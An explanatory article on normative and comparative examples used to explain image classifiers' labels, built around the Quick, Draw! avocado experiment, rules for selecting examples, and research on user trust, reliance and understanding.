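# Normative and comparative examples: showing AI users the predicted class or its competitors

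## What are normative and comparative examples?

Normative and comparative examples are two kinds of picture that an AI system can show people to explain how it labelled an image. Suppose a player in an online drawing game has to draw an avocado. The player sketches an outline that is wide at the bottom and narrow at the top, but the game's recogniser never identifies it as an avocado. The game might then show normative examples, which are avocados that other people have drawn. "Normative" has no ethical meaning here and refers to the norm for a class, in this case what drawings of avocados usually look like. Or the game might show comparative examples, which come from other classes that the recogniser could confuse with an avocado, such as pears and potatoes that resemble the player's sketch.

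The two terms go back to *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), which tested both kinds of example on 1,150 players of a real game. The avocado with its pears and potatoes comes from a retelling of that experiment in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022). Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a page of design guidance for people who build AI products, also presents the avocado drawings as a way to explain why a system behaved as it did.

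The game is Google Creative Lab's *Quick, Draw!* (2017), in which a neural network guesses what the player is drawing before the sketch is finished. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each round the game picks a concept at random from a list and gives the player 20 seconds to draw it. Between November 2016 and December 2019, players produced 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts, spending a median of 9.6 seconds per sketch.

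### From a drawing to a label

The recogniser is a classifier, a program that assigns each input (here a drawing, elsewhere a photograph or an X-ray) to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set of items already labelled by class. In Quick, Draw! the players supply these items. Whatever a player draws in a few seconds for the prompt "avocado" is labelled an avocado, however poor the drawing. Pera and colleagues note that some players wrote the word instead of drawing the object. Normative examples come from this same collection, so a system that chose them without checking would sometimes show a written word or a poor drawing.

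For each input, the classifier computes a probability for every class on its list, and these probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, which the user sees as the label. A bird classifier in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for example, spreads its probability over 200 species. For the avocado sketch, invented figures might be 0.45 for pear, 0.25 for potato, 0.20 for avocado and 0.10 for all other classes together. The predicted class is then pear, but a user who sees only that label doesn't learn that potato and avocado were the next most likely classes. The probabilities are scores produced by training, and a score of 0.45 does not guarantee that the label is right 45% of the time.

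Before the network produces these probabilities, it turns the drawing into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) take their embeddings from the last layer before the one that assigns the classes, and in one version each embedding has 512 numbers. Embeddings make it possible to treat similarity as distance. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, the player's sketch might be at (2, 5), a training pear at (2, 6) and a training avocado at (5, 9). The pear is 1 unit from the sketch and the avocado is 5 units away, so of these two the pear is the nearest neighbour, the training example whose embedding is closest to that of the input. One can also search within a single class, for the nearest avocado or the nearest potato. Liu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both find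 their examples this way.

The drawing that looks most like a given sketch often belongs to a different class. Pera and colleagues clustered the sketches of each concept by appearance and found that most concepts have a few standard forms. Fish face left or right, for example, and a pizza is either a slice or a whole pie. For concepts with several forms, they then found which cluster, out of all the concepts, looked most like each one. The match belonged to the same concept only 6.3% of the time. The closest match for the pizza slice was the triangle, and the whole pizza came 284th. They measured similarity with their own embedding, not the game's, but the problem is general. A player who draws a slice and gets whole pies as normative examples sees the right class but very little resemblance. Comparative examples have to resemble the input because they show what it could be confused with,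 but normative examples only have to belong to the class, so whether to pick the ones closest to the input is a separate decision.

Closeness in an embedding also does not guarantee that two pictures look alike to a person. Liu and colleagues show a case from a butterfly and moth classifier in which the nearest neighbour looked less like the test image than another picture that the search had not selected. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls of example-based explanations includes similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

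Normative and comparative examples, as the terms are used here, are real items from the training set. They differ from generated counterfactual images, the main subject of Delaney and colleagues' paper, which an algorithm makes by altering the input until the classifier's label changes.

### Intended class and predicted class

In the drawing game, "avocado" is the intended class and "pear" is the predicted class. The player knows the right answer because the game supplied it, so there is no risk that the player will come away believing the sketch was a pear. When the two classes differ, the normative examples show the intended class. The player can compare the sketch with other people's avocados and notice, for example, that most have a circle in the middle for the stone and the sketch doesn't, which is useful to know before the next round.

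In decision support, by contrast, a classifier assists someone who has to make a judgement, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, without knowing the answer in advance. There is no intended class, so the normative examples usually show the class the system predicted. If that prediction is wrong, the examples show the wrong class.

The avocado pictures that showed the player in the game what a sketch was missing can also support a false label. Suppose somebody has drawn a pear, and a second person, who never saw the prompt, has to sort the drawing into the right folder. The classifier labels it "avocado", probably because it looks like one, and the system explains the label by showing the same avocado pictures. All of them are genuine avocados with correct captions. They look a lot like the drawing because a nearest-neighbour search selected the avocados in the training set that resemble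 it most. The sorter sees a good match and files the pear under avocados.

Real classifiers produce such cases. Nguyen and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier wrongly labelled as a Caspian tern, next to photographs of actual Caspian terns that look deceptively similar to it. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), a classifier misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the explanation consists of training 0s that look like 6s. Anyone who can read numbers has a fair chance of spotting the error with the 6, but few people could spot the one with the tern. The difference between the game and decision support is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much the user can tell about the input without the system's help.

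Comparative examples also change roles. In the game, they may include the predicted class, so the player sees the kind of pear that the recogniser mistook the avocado for. In decision support, they may include the true class, so the sorter would see a pear and could choose it. Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two uses of examples, justification and neutral decision support. In justification, the system shows the predicted label with the nearest neighbour from that class. In neutral decision support, it shows the nearest neighbour from every class and withholds the predicted label, which leaves the decision with the person.

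Showing one picture per class is easy when there are two classes, as with pneumonia, but impractical with 200 kinds of bird. Nguyen and colleagues therefore show only the most probable classes. In their test with people, they used one photograph from each of the top five. A set with one or more examples from the predicted class and from each of several competitors is a mixed-class display. It can help the user only if the true class is among those the classifier ranked highly.

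### Three outcomes

Whether examples of either kind do any good depends on what one wants from them, and researchers have measured at least three things.

Perceived capability is how good people think the system is. Researchers measure it with ratings, often alongside ratings of trust. It can change even when the system stays the same. In the Quick, Draw! experiment, players whose drawings were not recognised rated the recogniser as more capable after seeing normative examples, although the examples did not improve its accuracy.

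Understanding of mistakes is how well people know where and why the classifier goes wrong. Researchers can ask people whether they feel they understand, or test them, for example by having them predict the system's output for a new item. Self-reports are much easier to collect than test results, but they are weaker evidence.

Acceptance of the label is what people do with it, and it is usually tested with an accept-or-reject task. People see the input, the label and perhaps some examples, and say whether the label is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the standard definitions of the two possible errors, over-reliance (accepting a wrong label) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one).

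A made-up case shows why the two errors must be counted separately. A classifier labels 100 drawings and gets 80 right. Anna accepts every label, so she makes 80 correct decisions and over-relies on the 20 wrong labels. Ben accepts 70 of the 80 right labels and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so he makes 85 correct decisions, under-relies 10 times and over-relies 5 times. Anna may well have the higher opinion of the classifier. If a new display of examples led Ben to accept every label too, acceptance would go up, and perceived capability probably would as well, but his correct decisions would fall from 85 to 80.

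Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through people's decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. People may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway.

In an experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, people caught more of a simulated AI's errors when it explained itself with examples, but trusted it more when it listed ingredients. The participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level, with a recommendation from the AI. For half of the meals, the explanation was a set of four similar plates on the same side of the fat threshold, in effect normative examples of the predicted class. For the other half,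 it was a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. When the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the example plates and 48% of the time with the list. The plates might have helped by making the AI's mistakes visible. In one case, the photograph showed churros with chocolate and the examples were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Most participants nevertheless preferred the AI with the ingredient lists, and they rated their understanding of the recommendations the same with both explanations. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would therefore have recommended the lists, even though people corrected fewer errors with them. The experiment had no comparative examples, so it cannot show whether they work better or worse than normative ones.

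Examples can also make individual labels seem more or less correct without significantly changing people's trust. In two experiments with 349 people, Ford and colleagues found that examples made wrong readings of handwritten digits seem slightly more correct, with no significant effect on trust. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, gave 98 people digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Wrong labels seemed less correct when people saw more typical examples, closer to the centre of the predicted class, than when they saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Trust again showed no significant change.

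Understanding a system better can reasonably lower a person's opinion of its capability. A player who sees pears and potatoes may correctly conclude that the recogniser has trouble telling rounded outlines apart, and think less of it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suspected something similar when comparative examples did not always improve people's view of the system. The opposite case, in which people are content with explanations that teach them nothing, is more worrying. Delaney and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a simulated app that advised diabetics about insulin. Neither example-based nor counterfactual explanations improved people's knowledge compared with no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was incorrect.

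## How does a system choose the examples?

A training set may hold thousands of pears and a display has room for only a handful, so a system that explains itself with examples needs a rule for choosing them. This section compares five such rules, using the notation of Liu and colleagues. The classifier h gives the input x a label ŷ = h(x), the predicted class, and the function e(h) gives the classifier's embedding of any item. D is the training set, and D_ŷ is the part of it labeled ŷ. NN(x, e(h), D_ŷ) is the example in D_ŷ whose embedding is closest to that of x, measured by Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

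An invented case with two-number embeddings shows how much the rules can differ. A player has drawn an avocado, the classifier classifies it as a pear, and the sketch has the embedding (0, 0). The training set has four examples of each of three classes. An example at (a, b) is √(a² + b²) from the sketch, so the pear at (4, 1) is √17, or about 4.1, away.

| Class | Nearest to the sketch | Second | Third | Fourth |
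|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | (1, 0), distance 1.0 | (4, 1), 4.1 | (5, −1), 5.1 | (6, 0), 6.0 |
| Avocado | (−1.5, 0), 1.5 | (−3, 1), 3.2 | (−3.5, −2), 4.0 | (−4, 1), 4.1 |
| Potato | (0, 2), 2.0 | (0, 4), 4.0 | (1, 5), 5.1 | (−1, 5), 5.1 |

Three of the pears form a group on the right. The fourth is an odd pear at (1, 0), next to the sketch and more than 3 units from any other pear.

### The nearest example of the predicted class

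Liu and colleagues call the rule NN(x, e(h), D_ŷ) "justification". In the invented case, it returns the pear at (1, 0), at distance 1 from the sketch. No other training example is as close, so somebody who sees this pear beside the sketch has a fair reason to believe the label. The picture shows that the classifier represents a real pear in much the same way as the drawing. It doesn't show how unusual that pear is, or that the avocado is only half a unit further away.

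A search through all of D, rather than only D_ŷ, can return an example from a class other than the predicted one, which makes for an odd explanation ("this is a cat because it resembles this dog"). Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how often that happens under 14 ways of scoring relevance. With Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer, the top-ranked training example belonged to the predicted class 88% of the time on average, so about one explanation in eight would have contradicted the label. With distance between the raw inputs, the figure was 62%. The best measure, which compares the directions in which two examples would push the model's parameters during training, reached 99.6%. A search restricted to D_ŷ scores 100% by construction, but it hides the contradictions, and a user checking the label might well want to know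 that the closest example in D belonged to another class.

The nearest training example may also be far from the input. If the pear at (1, 0) were missing from the training set, the same rule would return the pear at (4, 1), four times as far away, and the display could present it under the same caption. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that use real training items, warn that this can happen where training data are sparse. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) raises the related question of the minimum similarity an explanation should have. A distance of 4.1 has meaning only within its own embedding, so a designer who wanted a cut-off would have to set a new one for each classifier.

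A training example shown to the user did not necessarily cause the predicted label. Microsoft's design guidance describes its avocado pictures as drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. That is true of the training avocados as a group, but a nearest-neighbour search does not test whether the ones displayed affected the prediction. Poché and colleagues treat that as a separate question, which researchers study with influence functions. These estimate how the model would change if one training example were removed. Influential examples can confuse users because they may not belong to the predicted class. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the example with the highest influence score belonged to that class only 37% of the time.

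### The nearest example of every class

For neutral decision support, a system shows the nearest example from every class y, NN(x, e(h), D_y), and withholds the predicted class ŷ. It now shows the sketch with the pear at distance 1, the avocado at 1.5 and the potato at 2.

Having the right answer on the screen is an improvement, but the rule does not correct the error by itself. Liu and colleagues assume that people will naturally choose the picture most similar to the input and answer with its class. A user who does this, and who judges similarity as the embedding does, will still answer "pear", because the pear is at a distance of 1 and the right answer is at 1.5. But the user now has a chance to notice something the distances don't capture, such as a circle representing the stone.

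Showing three pictures at equal size also deliberately hides how strongly the classifier favours one of them, but this discards information when the classifier is usually right. Each class is represented only by the member closest to the input, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may give people a distorted impression of the data as a whole. They also note that when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, the nearest examples from both sides may look too alike to tell apart, and examples from further away might show the difference better.

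A simpler, related rule shows only one comparative example, the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest training item from any class other than the predicted one. For the sketch, that is the avocado at 1.5, but a potato at (0, 1.2) would have replaced it. Poché and colleagues define "unlike" by what the model predicts for the example, whereas Liu and colleagues sort examples by their training labels. The definitions give different results when the classifier is wrong about a training item. An avocado that the classifier also mistakes for a pear does not count as unlike under Poché and colleagues' definition, although a person might learn a lot from seeing it.

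### One example from each of the K most probable classes

When there are too many classes to show, *PCNN* keeps the K classes the classifier rates most probable and runs a nearest-neighbour search in each. Nguyen and colleagues measured distance in the classifier's features. They used K = 10 when a second model re-ranked the classifier's guesses, and K = 5 when people viewed the pictures, to keep the display readable.

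Suppose the classifier gives the sketch the probabilities invented earlier: pear 0.45, potato 0.25, avocado 0.20. At K = 1 the system again shows the nearest pear. At K = 2 it shows the nearest pear and the nearest potato, at distances 1 and 2. It adds the nearest avocado only at K = 3, although that avocado is closer to the sketch than the potato is. The order by probability can differ from the order by distance because the classifier does not compute its probabilities from distances to individual training examples.

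At K = 2 the display is arguably worse than one with no competitor. The pear beats the potato by a whole unit, but it would have beaten the avocado by only half a unit, and showing a competitor suggests that the system has included the serious alternatives. The harm depends on the task. In an accept-or-reject task, a user who finds neither picture convincing can still correctly reject the label, but a user who has to name the class can't pick the true one from the display.

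Nguyen and colleagues report how often the true class is among the K classes their bird classifier rates most probable. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives the share of the classifier's mistakes in which the true class is not among those K.

| K | True species among the K | Mistakes with the true species missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 32% |
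| 5 | 97.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 10% |

Competitors are shown to expose wrong labels, so the classifier's mistakes are the cases that matter. The classifier is wrong on 14.14% of the photographs, and at K = 5 the display leaves out the true species for 2.52% of all photographs. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the display contains no picture of the right bird for 18% of the mistakes, so five classes are less complete than the middle column makes them look. The same calculation gives 12% for the car-model classifier and 9% for the dog-breed classifier.

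These percentages do not carry over directly to the experiment with people, where the display used a more accurate ranking. For that ranking, the second model reorders the classifier's ten most probable species, which raises accuracy to 88.6%. Reordering cannot correct the 1.36% of photographs whose true species is outside those ten. These photographs make up about 12% of the improved system's mistakes (1.36 out of 11.41), and no choice of K up to ten would display the right species for them.

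### The nearest of one class and the furthest of the other

A display can also include competitors and still push the user towards the predicted label. Liu and colleagues tested a method called persuasive decision support, which does this for problems with two classes. It shows the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other class.

If the potatoes are left out of the invented case, this rule picks the pear at distance 1 and the avocado at (−4, 1), which is 4.1 away. The user never sees the closer avocado, at distance 1.5. Few people shown a pear that resembles the sketch and an avocado that doesn't would choose the avocado. Both pictures are genuine and correctly captioned, and the layout is the same as under the neutral rule, with one picture per class, so the user can't tell from the screen which rule is in use.

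When the label is right, the exaggerated contrast makes an already easy decision easier. When it is wrong, the example shown from the true class is the one least similar to the input. Liu and colleagues warn that this may lead to over-reliance or even to support that works against the user. They used the rule to test the quality of embeddings and do not recommend it in practice. The furthest example may also be an outlier. In the Quick, Draw! collection, for instance, the "avocado" furthest from a sketch could be the written word instead of a drawing.

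### The most typical example of a class

A typical example depends only on the class, whereas all the rules so far start from the input. By one standard definition, the typical example of a class c is the member of D_c with the smallest total distance to all the other members, which statisticians call the medoid. Poché and colleagues include methods that search for medoids in their list of ways to find prototypes, which are items that represent a class or a dataset.

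For the pears, the totals are 7.6 for (4, 1), 7.8 for (5, −1), 8.7 for (6, 0) and 12.3 for (1, 0). The most typical pear is therefore (4, 1), by a small margin, and it lies 4.1 from the sketch. The classifier's error looked reasonable beside the pear at distance 1, but it doesn't beside this one, because the sketch plainly differs from a typical pear.

Ford and Keane use a more elaborate version. They build a prototype image for each class by taking the median value of every pixel, then score each candidate by its squared difference from the prototype, counting only the regions of the image that matter most to the classifier. The three candidates with the lowest scores become the explanation. As in the invented case, the examples chosen for handwritten Kannada digits were further from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours (6.87 against 4.92 on average) but closer to the prototype (4.14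 against 5.55). The way the centre is defined can matter when candidates have similar scores. If the centre of the pears were a median, (4, 1) and (5, −1) would tie.

Because the score does not depend on x, a system that ranks the whole class this way shows the same pictures for every input with the same label. The user learns what the class looks like but not why this particular drawing was assigned to it. Typical examples can also make users doubt correct labels. If the sketch at (0, 0) had really been an unusual pear, the most typical pear would have been just as far away, and a cautious user might have rejected the correct label.

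A system can show the most typical example from each of several classes. The most typical avocado is at (−3, 1), 3.2 from the sketch, and the most typical potato is at (0, 4), 4.0 away. The sketch therefore looks most like an avocado when the display uses typical examples, but most like a pear when it uses nearest neighbours. The coordinates were chosen to produce this reversal, and others would produce the opposite. Still, the example shows that changing only which example represents each class can change which class a mixed-class display favours.

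In the drawing game, the same choice arises within the intended class, because a normative display could show either the nearest avocado, at a distance of 1.5, or the most typical one, at 3.2. The nearest avocado shows the player a small change that might have been enough, while the typical one shows what most people draw and is probably more useful to a player whose sketch is far from the norm. A class with several standard forms, such as pizza drawn whole or as a slice, needs more than one typical example because a single medoid can show only one form.

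### Choices that change together

Two displays that use different rules to select examples usually differ in other ways too, so researchers who compare them in an experiment may attribute an effect to the rule when something else caused it.

Which examples a system should choose may depend on how many it shows. *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) asked 24 adults to choose pictures for teaching someone to recognise an alien species whose members varied along a single scale from one creature to another. When allowed one picture, they most often chose the midpoint (26% of trials), though a fair number chose an extreme. With two pictures, they most often chose the two ends of the scale, and with three, the two ends and the middle. The participants were teaching a category, not explaining a classifier's label, but their choices suggest that the best pair need not include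 the best single example.

One of the formulas that Qiu and colleagues compared with these choices scores a whole set at a time. It selects the set S that maximises the total similarity between each member of the class and the member of S closest to it. In terms of distance, the best single pear is still (4, 1), but the best pair is (1, 0) with either (5, −1) or (6, 0), which tie. This leaves out the typical pear and brings back the odd pear beside the sketch, because the pair has to cover the whole class. If the formula also rewards distance between the chosen examples, it selects the two extremes, (1, 0) and (6, 0). A designer who shows two representative pears instead of one could therefore reintroduce the picture that made the error look reasonable.

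The effect of the number of classes is hard to isolate. Going from justification to neutral support in a two-class problem adds a picture and a class and removes the AI's label. If people then make better decisions, any of the three changes could be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues used five pictures in both of their displays, one with five birds from the predicted species and one with a bird from each of five species. That rules out the number of pictures as an explanation, but the displays still differ in how fully they show each class, and perhaps in how closely the pictures match the input. With three pictures each, for example, the three nearest pears are on average 3.4 from the invented sketch, while the nearest pear, avocado and potato are on average 1.5 away. Those two displays therefore differ in how close the pictures are to the sketch as well as in the number of classes.

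Designers must also decide what text to show with the examples. Class names let a user turn a visual match into an answer, even when the bird is unfamiliar. The AI's label tells the user which answer the system favours before they compare any pictures. Liu and colleagues withheld it under both the neutral and the persuasive rule, so the label cannot explain a difference between those two. A confidence score can also affect the user's decision. Nguyen and colleagues write that they did not display confidence scores for the classes, yet the sample screens in their paper show the system's confidence in its predicted label, 10% in one case and 100% in another. A participant who read "10%" had a reason to reject the label regardless of the photographs.

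Finally, the same rule chooses different pictures in a different embedding. To check whether a measure of similarity reflects the classifier, Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples twice, once with a trained model and once with a model whose parameters were random. Distance between raw inputs doesn't use the model, so it gives the same ranking both times. Examples chosen this way may look convincing, but they would look just as convincing for an untrained classifier. Distance in the last hidden layer passed the test, but distance over all the hidden layers together failed it.

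The classifier's own embedding has the opposite weakness, because people may not see the similarity it measures. Liu and colleagues model this in their simulations by giving each feature its own weight in the distance. Suppose a viewer gives differences along the first coordinate three times as much weight as the classifier does. For that viewer, the nearest pear is 3 units from the sketch, the avocado 4.5 and the potato still 2, so the classifier's best match is a pear and the viewer's is a potato. A designer could pick the examples with a second model trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, and people would then see the resemblance. But that model did not produce the label, and Liu and colleagues argue that examples chosen this way amount to persuasion instead of justification. They therefore trained a single embedding both to classify and to match human judgements, and found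 that it helped people classify images more accurately than an embedding trained only to classify did.

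## What did the QuickDraw experiment find?

When the game failed to recognise a drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the recogniser better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinion of it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook studied 1,150 people who were playing a real game and looking at their own drawings, whereas Ford and colleagues recruited people online to judge digits somebody else had written. Google lists Jongejan among the people who built the game, which may explain how the researchers could run an experiment inside it.

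### What the players saw

According to The Daily Dot's *Google wants to teach its AI how to recognize doodling* (2016), a game consists of six prompts, and each round ends when the network guesses correctly or 20 seconds run out. An unrecognised drawing is therefore one the network failed to guess in time. The network may be weak, but the player may also be slow or draw badly, and normative and comparative examples draw attention to different causes.

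Players see explanations after they finish drawing. Google's page for the game has one caption for failures, "It thought your drawing looked more like these", and another for successes, "It also thought your drawing looked like these". Labels beneath the captions mark the correct match and the second and third closest matches. After the game recognised a Bustle writer's drawing of a rabbit, it showed her other people's drawings of a rhinoceros and a duck as similar to hers. This is in effect a comparative display, although the public page may differ from the version in the experiment.

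*Context Sight*, a set of slides by Yuan and Bertini, includes an example inspired by the experiment in which the closest matches for a failed avocado sketch are pear, onion and potato, with avocado fourth. A display of the three closest matches would therefore contain no avocados. The player would learn what the network had confused the sketch with, but would have to work out alone what was wrong with it as an avocado. The normative display shows other people's avocados, but not that the network matched the sketch most closely to a pear.

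The paper's abstract does not specify how the system measured similarity when it picked the examples. Delaney and colleagues describe the normative examples as similar drawings from the same class, which suggests that the system looked for avocados close to the player's sketch, but the description would also fit a looser choice. This matters for the result because an avocado that closely resembles the failed sketch may make the network look unreasonable for rejecting it, whereas a neat, typical avocado makes the sketch look poor.

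### The ratings

The players rated how well they understood the system and how capable they thought it was. The abstract and Delaney and colleagues' summary together give this pattern:

| | Normative examples | Comparative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing not recognised | Felt understanding and perceived capability both rose | No consistent improvement |
| Drawing recognised | No effect | No effect |

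The two accounts of the top right-hand cell differ slightly. According to the abstract, comparative examples "did not always improve perceptions of the algorithm", so they may have done so on some measure or in some group of players. Delaney and colleagues write that the benefits of normative examples did not extend to comparative ones, which is closer to a null result. Neither account reports that comparative examples made opinions worse, so they give designers no evidence that such examples lower trust.

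The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and it reports no mean ratings or margins of error. The same is true of the summaries by Delaney and colleagues and by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. With 1,150 players, a difference can be statistically reliable but too small to matter to a designer.

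The table also isn't enough to conclude that normative examples beat comparative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players rate the system's capability on a five-point scale, and the average is 3.0 without examples, 3.2 with comparative examples and 3.4 with normative ones. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between any two has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Normative examples then beat no examples by 0.4, or 2.8 standard errors, which is significant by the usual threshold of about 2. Comparative examples beat no examples by 0.2, or 1.4 standard errors, which isn't significant. But normative examples also beat comparative ones by only 0.2, so that difference isn't significant either. Only a direct test of one kind against the other can establish that they differ, and none of the three accounts mentions one.

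The central result is also based on fewer than 1,150 players, because it concerns only those whose drawings failed. To use invented figures again, if 30% of drawings had failed and the players had been split evenly between normative, comparative and no examples, each group would have had about 115 people. With groups of that size, a modest benefit from comparative examples could easily go undetected.

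### Why successes made no difference

When the game recognises a player's drawing of an avocado, little needs explaining, and seeing a few more avocado drawings gives the player no obvious reason to think better or worse of the network.

Ford and colleagues found the same asymmetry with handwritten digits. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in their first experiment rated wrong labels significantly higher with examples (1.82) than without (1.62). The difference for correct labels (4.73 with examples, 4.67 without) was not significant. Ratings of correct labels were already so close to the top of the scale that examples could hardly raise them. Something similar may have happened in the drawing game, though a player who has just had one drawing recognised could still give the system less than the top rating for capability.

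Normative examples raised players' overall rating of the drawing game's recogniser, but trust in Ford and colleagues' classifier did not change significantly. One possible reason is that the examples came from different classes. Ford and colleagues showed digits from the class the classifier had wrongly chosen, which can make a particular mistake look understandable. The drawing game showed the class the player had been trying to draw, which can lead players to think the mistake was partly theirs.

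### Surprise, or too many classes?

The weak results for comparative examples need explaining, because theory suggested they would do well. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), summarizing Miller's work on how people explain things, note in *EUCA* that explanations are usually contrastive. People who ask why something happened tend to want to know why it happened instead of something else. A player whose drawing of an avocado isn't recognized would naturally ask "why a pear and not an avocado?", and pictures of pears seem to answer that question more directly than pictures of avocados.

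Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the algorithm's limitations and may have surprised people. A player who draws what seems to be an obvious avocado, and then sees an onion offered as a close match, learns that the network can't tell apart two things that any person can. If the same player instead sees a row of avocados with stones in the middle, they may notice that their sketch has no stone and excuse the network's mistake. On this account, both kinds of example help the player make sense of the failure, but the comparative ones also give evidence of the network's limitations.

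A study by Springer and Whittaker, which Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, shows that explanations can have this effect. Their system predicted the emotional tone of people's own written experiences and highlighted the words it had used. Users had assumed the system was more sophisticated, and were disappointed when the highlights showed that it scored individual words and ignored the wider context. Their opinion of its performance fell as they used it. The parallel is only partial, because a highlighted word shows something about how the system reached its answer, while a picture of an onion shows only what the network treated as similar.

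Delaney and colleagues suggest that showing players examples from as many as three competing classes at once, rather than surprise, may have cancelled the benefit. With a pear, an onion and a potato, the player has to make three comparisons instead of the one needed for a row of avocados, and the sketch may resemble each of the three for a different reason. Jin and colleagues, summarizing Miller, also mention that people prefer simple explanations that select a few causes, and Microsoft's design guidance lists showing too many examples as a common pitfall. Delaney and colleagues cite other research in which people took longer on tasks with counterfactuals, found them harder and were less accurate.

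But showing several alternatives is not always harmful. Bove (2023), a thesis on explaining machine learning to users, tested people's understanding as well as their satisfaction and found that counterfactual examples were easier to understand when several were shown. This counts against a simple version of Delaney and colleagues' explanation, in which more alternatives always cause more confusion. It does not rule the explanation out, because several counterfactuals can all lead to the same alternative outcome, such as three ways to get a loan approved, whereas a pear, an onion and a potato are three different wrong answers.

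The null result for recognised drawings bears on both explanations. The writer's rabbit was shown with a rhinoceros, which is surely surprising, yet comparative examples did not lower players' ratings after a success. If exposing odd similarities were enough to damage the network's reputation, we would expect some damage here too. Perhaps players are more forgiving when the network answers correctly. Delaney and colleagues' explanation has less trouble with this result. On their account, clutter cancels the benefit of the normative display, and after a success that display brought no benefit even without clutter. However, the precision of the null result is unknown, so it is weak evidence.

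A third possibility is that players wanted to see how to draw an avocado properly, which normative examples show and comparative examples don't. The network also guesses aloud during the round, so a player may already have heard "pear" and "potato" before the explanation appeared. The comparative examples would then have repeated what the player already knew.

### An experiment that would separate them

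Showing one competing class instead of three would reduce both clutter and surprise. Both explanations therefore predict better ratings, and an improvement would not show which of them was right. Surprise would fall because the second and third matches are less like the sketch than the first, so showing them gives the player more chances to be surprised by a poor match. If each competing class independently had a 30% chance of surprising the player, showing three would cause at least one surprise 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

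A useful experiment would therefore vary the two separately. Before it began, the researchers could show failed drawings to people outside the study and ask which other classes each drawing might be mistaken for. A match that many of them named would count as expected, and one that nobody named as unexpected. The researchers would then choose from the network's real close matches, so that no display misrepresented it, and show three pictures every time, so that the amount to look at stayed the same. Compared with players who saw no examples, the two explanations predict:

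| Competing classes on the screen | If surprise is the problem | If the number of classes is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One, expected | Ratings rise | Ratings rise |
| Three, all expected | Ratings rise | No rise |
| One, unexpected | No rise | Ratings rise |
| Three, all unexpected | No rise | No rise |

The second and third rows would distinguish between the two causes. If both are at work, only the first row would show a rise. If no row showed a rise, the missing avocado would become the most likely cause, and the researchers could test it by replacing one competitor's picture in each display with a picture of the intended class. They should also ask the players how surprised they were, since a picture that surprised outsiders may not have surprised the person who drew the sketch.

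Nobody appears to have published this experiment or a replication of the original one. The closest recent study with sketches, *SketchXplain* (2026), generates them to explain how a classifier labelled a photograph, for instance by drawing only the grille and headlights of a Jeep. In interviews, participants liked sketches that concentrated on a few features and found more detailed ones confusing. That fits the preference for simple explanations, but the study did not compare examples of one class with examples of its competitors.

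In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw which features had mattered (p = 0.015). They also reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who had the AI's help without explanations (p = 0.039). Eleven participants described example-based explanations as easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications, while six called counterfactual ones helpful and easy to read. These results point in the same direction as those from the drawing game, but the significant differences were not between counterfactuals and examples, and a counterfactual about a loan is a different kind of explanation from someone's drawing.

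The finding about normative and comparative examples rests on a single experiment. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also tested example-based explanations of a classifier, but it varied the examples' appearance and on-screen layout.

### Feeling that one understands

The players said how well they understood the recogniser, but the paper reports no test of their understanding. A simple test would have been to show each player some strangers' drawings after the explanation and ask whether the network would recognise them, or what it would call them.

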